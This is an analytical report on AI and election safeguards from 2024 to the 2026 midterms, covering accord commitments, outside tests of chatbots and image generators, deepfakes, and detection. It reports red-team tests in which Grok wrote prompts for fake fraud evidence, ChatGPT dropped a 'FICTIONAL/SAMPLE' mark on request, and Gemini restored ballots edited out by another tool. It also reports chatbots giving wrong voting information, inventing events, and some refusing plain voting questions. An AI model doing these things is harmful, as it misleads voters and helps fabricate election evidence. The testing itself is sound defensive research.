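By their own accounts, the companies met 75 of the 196 commitments that applied to them, or 38 percent. Google and OpenAI met all eight. ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok met six each, Amazon and Truepic five, and Adobe, Anthropic and Snap four. X met one. Seven companies met none, and two of them, NetApp and Zefr, earned no partial credit either.

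The Brennan Center found that many signatories had not reported their progress despite repeated invitations, and that several had reported none. Only 12 answered the Center's own request. Across the three rounds, the companies that responded addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average.

The low scores for assessing models and for transparency matter most. A developer that has not tested its model does not know which harmful requests the model will fulfill, and election officials cannot plan around a company's actions if the company does not publish them.

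The scores can understate or overstate what a company did. Microsoft received no credit for assessing its models because its three replies did not mention any such assessments, though it may have made some. Amazon received full credit on the same commitment after an employee's reply (Schrantz, 2025) described tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, among others, but did not mention elections. The Brennan Center had asked Amazon about the accord and a separate set of White House commitments in one message, which may explain the general answer but does not justify full credit for assessing election risks.

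### Why self-reports cannot show that a safeguard worked

Even an honest and detailed report usually describes what a company did rather than what effect it had. TikTok told the Brennan Center that it had found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies in the third quarter of 2024 before anyone reported them. That figure covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. If TikTok removed 1,000 videos and found 970 of them itself, it could have missed ten others or 100,000. To estimate that number, researchers would need to check a random sample of everything on the platform.

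Microsoft's figures have a similar limitation. The company reported that its awareness campaigns outside the United States reached more than 350 million people and drew almost three million engagements, or fewer than one for every hundred people reached. Neither number shows whether anyone became better at recognizing a fake or more likely to check a polling place. To find that out, Microsoft would have needed to compare people who saw the campaigns with similar people who did not.

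The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. The safeguards may have helped, or few people may have seriously tried to get around them, so the finding does not show whether the safeguards worked.

Outsiders can test some safeguards directly by asking an AI system for prohibited material and counting the refusals, or by uploading marked images to a platform and checking which ones it labels. But the accord gave no independent group the right to audit a company, and the companies had not agreed on common measures of progress. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a shared fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors. It also tested chatbots directly, and *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported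 that the tests had found significant flaws.

### After 2024

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. The Munich Security Conference, which coordinates the signatories, had brought some of them together with political leaders in Rio de Janeiro that November. In February 2025 it held a roundtable with 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the accord and its future. As of November 2025, its page on the accord listed no later meetings or new commitments.

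Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) proposed a better successor to the accord, under which companies would keep their trust and safety teams staffed between elections, test their products more thoroughly, give data to independent researchers and continue to work together. They would also publish enforcement figures and the error rates of their automated systems, following the Santa Clara Principles, an existing transparency standard for social media companies. These proposals would have made the 2024 promises much easier to check.

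Some companies continued with their own efforts, which they can start or stop whenever they choose. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI opened an election "war room" in October 2026 to watch for misuse of its products during the midterms.

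## How the safeguards performed, from the 2024 elections to the 2026 midterms

In its recap of 2024, Aspen Digital concluded that the worst had not happened, at least not at scale. It treated the New Hampshire robocall, a fake recording in Slovakia and a deepfake photo of an opposition politician in Bangladesh as worrying but isolated cases. It thought Meliorator had a bigger effect. A Russia-backed campaign used this AI software to run fake social media personas, some with over 100,000 followers. The recap is an institutional document and does not quote Lawson.

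Simon and Altay (2025) collected evidence from more countries in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and the counts they cite are low.

| Place or source | What researchers or companies counted | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and French elections | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases combined |
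| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Misinformation examples collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | Less than 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organization | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The two accounts disagree about Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing election fraud went viral two days before the 2023 vote. Aspen Digital wrote that the recording caused the candidate's defeat. Simon and Altay consider its effect unclear, since distrust of institutions and pro-Russian sentiment could also explain the result. Their view is more convincing, because the fact that the candidate lost after the recording spread is not evidence that it caused the loss.

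Simon and Altay also explain why they had expected small effects. Before a fake can change an election, someone must make it, voters must see it, and it must alter what they do. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but voters still have limited attention and most rely on a few sources they trust. People who want false stories can already find plenty, and a miscaptioned photograph often works as well as a polished deepfake. Even professional campaigns' contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, according to a review of 40 field experiments.

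### What 2024 says about Lawson's ranking of risks

Lawson had been less worried about deepfakes going unchecked in the presidential race than in local ones, and these counts don't contradict him. They are much weaker evidence about hyperlocal voter suppression, because nearly all of them cover material that went viral or reached a fact-checker. A text message to a few hundred voters in one town may do neither, so the counts would likely be low whether such messages were rare or common.

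The argument about persuasion is also weaker here. Someone who sends a false waiting time for a polling place only has to convince voters that the trip isn't worth it, without changing their politics. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, as in the county and town races Lawson had in mind. They also cite an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million voters that had small but measurable effects on turnout, the kind of change Lawson feared in key places.

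The evidence counts against the idea that AI makes local suppression dangerous. Aspen Digital acknowledged that bad actors can get similar results without it. On the liar's dividend, none of the figures measure how often a politician dismissed a real recording as fake, or whether voters believed the denial.

The New Hampshire case supports Lawson's doubts about penalties, because prosecutors identified and located the man behind the calls but failed to convict him. According to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Gardner and Cleland, 2026), the FCC fined the man, a consultant, $6 million, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every state charge. The defense had argued that the laws on voter suppression and impersonating candidates did not apply, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not on the ballot.

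### Tests of AI systems in 2024

Several company safeguards failed in 2024 when outsiders tried them.

At a workshop in January 2024, researchers and election officials put voting questions to five chatbots. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong and that Mixtral and Llama 2 also did badly. Four of the five wrongly stated that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before the election, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019. A voter who believed the chatbot might have stayed home, even though no one had tried to deceive them.

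CBS later found that ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong information about mail ballots and early voting in key states, while Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot refused election questions. Aspen Digital's *AI Elections Newsletter* summarized that test and another in which researchers used AI voice tools to clone American and European politicians. One of the cloned voices warned of violence at polling places and told voters to stay home. The newsletter also covered a test of platforms by the campaign group Global Witness, which submitted ads with false information about voting in the European elections. TikTok approved all of the ads and YouTube approved some, although the ads broke both companies' rules.

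Image generators were no more reliable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tried 40 prompts about the presidential election on four of them, and its *Fake Image Factories* reported that they produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney then promised to block images of Biden and Trump, but *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) found that it still made misleading pictures of them in half the tests.

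OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the major-party candidates in the month before the election. Many of those requests may have been harmless. Like TikTok's removal figures, the number does not include whatever got through.

### Voting questions in 2026

The council had asked developers to send voters to official sources and give equally good answers in every language. By the 2026 midterms, chatbots had become much better at answering practical questions about voting. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, tested them on when, where and how to vote and on who is eligible. Bode and Groome (2026) reported in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that answers were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time, although some models refused to answer. The 2024 workshop used different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is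 too large to be explained by the different questions alone.

An error rate of 5 to 8 percent still matters for a question with one correct answer. If 100,000 people each asked one question, 5,000 to 8,000 would get a wrong reply. Accuracy was also consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so the developers had not met the council's request on languages more than two years after it became public.

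Anthropic published its own test, which used more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Its model Opus 4.7 searched the web in response to 92% of them, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 95%. These percentages match Greene's but measure something different. Searching makes an outdated answer less likely, but the chatbot can still pick a poor source or misread a good one.

Few voters were in a position to benefit from better chatbot answers, because most did not ask chatbots about the election. About half of American adults used chatbots by June 2026, according to a Pew survey cited in States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026). But Bode and Groome cite another Pew survey in which only 8% had used one for information about the 2026 election.

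### Old conspiracy theories and new falsehoods

The Brennan Center tested AI systems from February to August 2026 for its study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Staff posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Sonar. They drew on election deniers' social media feeds and pressed any chatbot that disagreed. None of the chatbots endorsed any of the theories.

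This surprised Larry Norden, the former council member, who had feared that chatbots would flatter users by agreeing with them. Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots often praised a user's patriotism but still presented the facts.

The details were much less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and as many had broken links or misleading citations. For instance, Claude correctly rejected the claim that bribing one worker could rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present. Ahmed noted that no state requires this.

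Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Such removals are a problem for any safeguard that relies on official sources. Norden did not know what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted federal agency published false information about elections. The council's advice works better for voting rules, because state and local offices set and publish most of them.

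Chatbots have more material to draw on when a theory has circulated for years. Norden was fairly relaxed about newer theories, since they tend to repeat old themes such as fraudulent mail ballots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) offers some support for that view. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did well, though the AI summaries in some search engines deserved more caution.

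A personal accusation is harder to check, because there may be no earlier fact-check of anything like it. On 20 October, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video with links to Russia, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who checked the story with one of these tools could have become more convinced of it.

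### Requests for fake evidence

The Brennan Center's staff also asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud in any image or video tool. Most refused. Grok wrote them, noting that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. In a later run, it wrote the prompts again without that remark.

Every image, video or audio tool that the staff then tried made some convincing fakes. The fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT had refused a similar request for a picture of drop box stuffing in August 2024. In early 2026, however, ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes.

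Some refusals were easy to get around. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a visible "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" mark, but a faster version removed the mark on request. A tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail. Staff uploaded the result to Gemini, which put the ballots back. Each request looks fairly harmless alone, so a developer that checks only its own users' prompts will have trouble catching a fake made with two companies' tools.

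The staff repeated the tests on six image generators in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements at only one company. OpenAI had removed the difference between the two versions of ChatGPT, which now drew cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud. Gemini had stopped putting a visible mark on its images. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

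These tests only partly cover the council's request that developers combat deceptive use of public figures' faces and voices, because a picture of an unknown person at a drop box doesn't imitate a public figure. But Norden said the tools sometimes added real officials and government seals that the staff had not requested, which is the kind of failure the council wanted to prevent. The Tow Center at Columbia University tested likenesses more directly by asking six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review described the companies' restrictions as a patchwork.

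Fake evidence of fraud fits poorly into the council's three categories, and Lawson touched on it only when he predicted misleading content during a disputed result. By 2026 it was a practical problem. Gardner and Cleland report that someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County during California's June primary to support claims of fraud. They found that election officials had become more worried about this kind of fake than about fake candidate advertisements.

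None of these tests measured whether a chatbot would write hundreds of false text messages about local waiting times, or whether the developer would notice. The safeguard against Lawson's main near-term concern therefore has the least evidence.

### Recognizing AI-made media

Lawson's doubts about detection still held for chatbots in 2026. When Brennan Center staff uploaded the fakes and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. Some invented an event to explain the picture or credited it to a real photographer.

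Chatbots fail to spot AI-generated images partly because they don't look for provenance metadata. Since 2 August 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required companies to add this data to the images their tools generate and to offer the public a free way to check them. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots were not looking for the data. Gemini did read it, and its performance improved. Gemini was also suitably careful, telling users what the metadata showed and advising them to consult other sources.

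Norden pointed out that the law does not require one company's labels to be readable by another company's tools. A voter who gets a picture from a neighbor seldom knows which AI system made it, so they would have to try one company's checker after another.

Teaching people to recognize fakes by eye, which Lawson had favored, looks less promising than it did in 2024. Bernard (2026) judged in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that AI images had become nearly impossible to tell from real ones. The council's warning against "spot-the-deepfake" stories has held up better.

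### Lawson's move to OpenAI and the company's 2026 safeguards

Lawson had joined OpenAI by 2025. His Stanford Law School biography does not list elections among his duties in product policy or specify which company rules he has worked on. There is no basis for crediting OpenAI's election safeguards to him.

OpenAI's plan for the midterms, announced in May 2026, covered voting information, cybersecurity, marking AI-made images and enforcing its usage policies. The part closest to the council's checklists was a partnership with Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local election officials and monitors changes. On 20 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now displayed this information, including registration rules, deadlines and voting locations, in multiple languages.

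Harper's doubts about third-party services apply here. An answer inside ChatGPT is more convenient than the link the council asked for, but the voter then depends on how quickly Democracy Works learns that a polling place has moved. The announcement also came late, two weeks before election day and after early voting had begun in Texas.

Other parts of the plan went beyond the checklists. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported that OpenAI would show live vote counts from the Associated Press, offer its security products to registered makers of voting systems and brief the national associations of state election officials. OpenAI also endorsed two bills in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act.

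In October, OpenAI also reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 articles. This is the kind of account enforcement that the council wanted companies to fund. It limited the operation, but only after real news outlets had published some of the articles.

### The Paxton advertisement

In the weeks before 9 September, the campaign of Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, also openly released a deepfake of him. The realistic advertisement showed an AI-made Talarico delivering some of his own most controversial statements. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that the remarks were real, but that the ad changed some of the wording and removed some of the context.

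Company safeguards can do little about an advertisement like this. A developer can refuse to imitate Talarico, but a campaign with money can find another tool or hire someone to run an open model. Provenance metadata or a watermark would confirm that AI made the video, but not show how far its words depart from what Talarico said. To judge that, viewers need someone to compare the video with his original remarks. Reporters did so in a nationally followed Senate race, but a candidate for county commissioner could not count on the same scrutiny.

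A label may not undo the harm either. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that viewers can keep their negative feelings about a politician even when they recognize that an ad is synthetic.

Texas law did not easily apply to Paxton's ad. The state has prohibited deceptive fabricated videos of candidates since 2019, but only within 30 days of an election, and the ad appeared nearly two months before. The ad also used real remarks, which would complicate any claim that it showed something that never happened. Gardner and Cleland defend narrow laws of this type because courts have struck down broader ones, including California's, which also covered parody and satire.

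Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that the liar's dividend was a bigger danger than voters falling for fakes. Lawson had said the same of the presidential race. A campaign that openly airs a synthetic version of its opponent gives everyone, including the opponent, a better excuse to dismiss real recordings.

### After 3 November

Bode and Groome published their assessment on 19 November, but the researchers they cite had presented their work at a meeting just before the vote. That work covers how AI systems behaved in tests, not how many voters saw a fake or stayed home because of one. The counts that Simon and Altay used for 2024 came partly from reports published after those elections, and comparable figures for the midterms will also take time.

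The meeting did produce evidence on one of the council's requests, that companies give trusted partners a direct way to report fakes. The policy analyst Isabel Linzer described a sizable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials. Norden had similarly complained in August that companies offered officials far less training than they should. He added that federal agencies had withdrawn much of their support, and that many officials would no longer trust it if it returned. A county clerk who received a report of a false text message in November 2026 therefore had fewer sources of help than in 2024.
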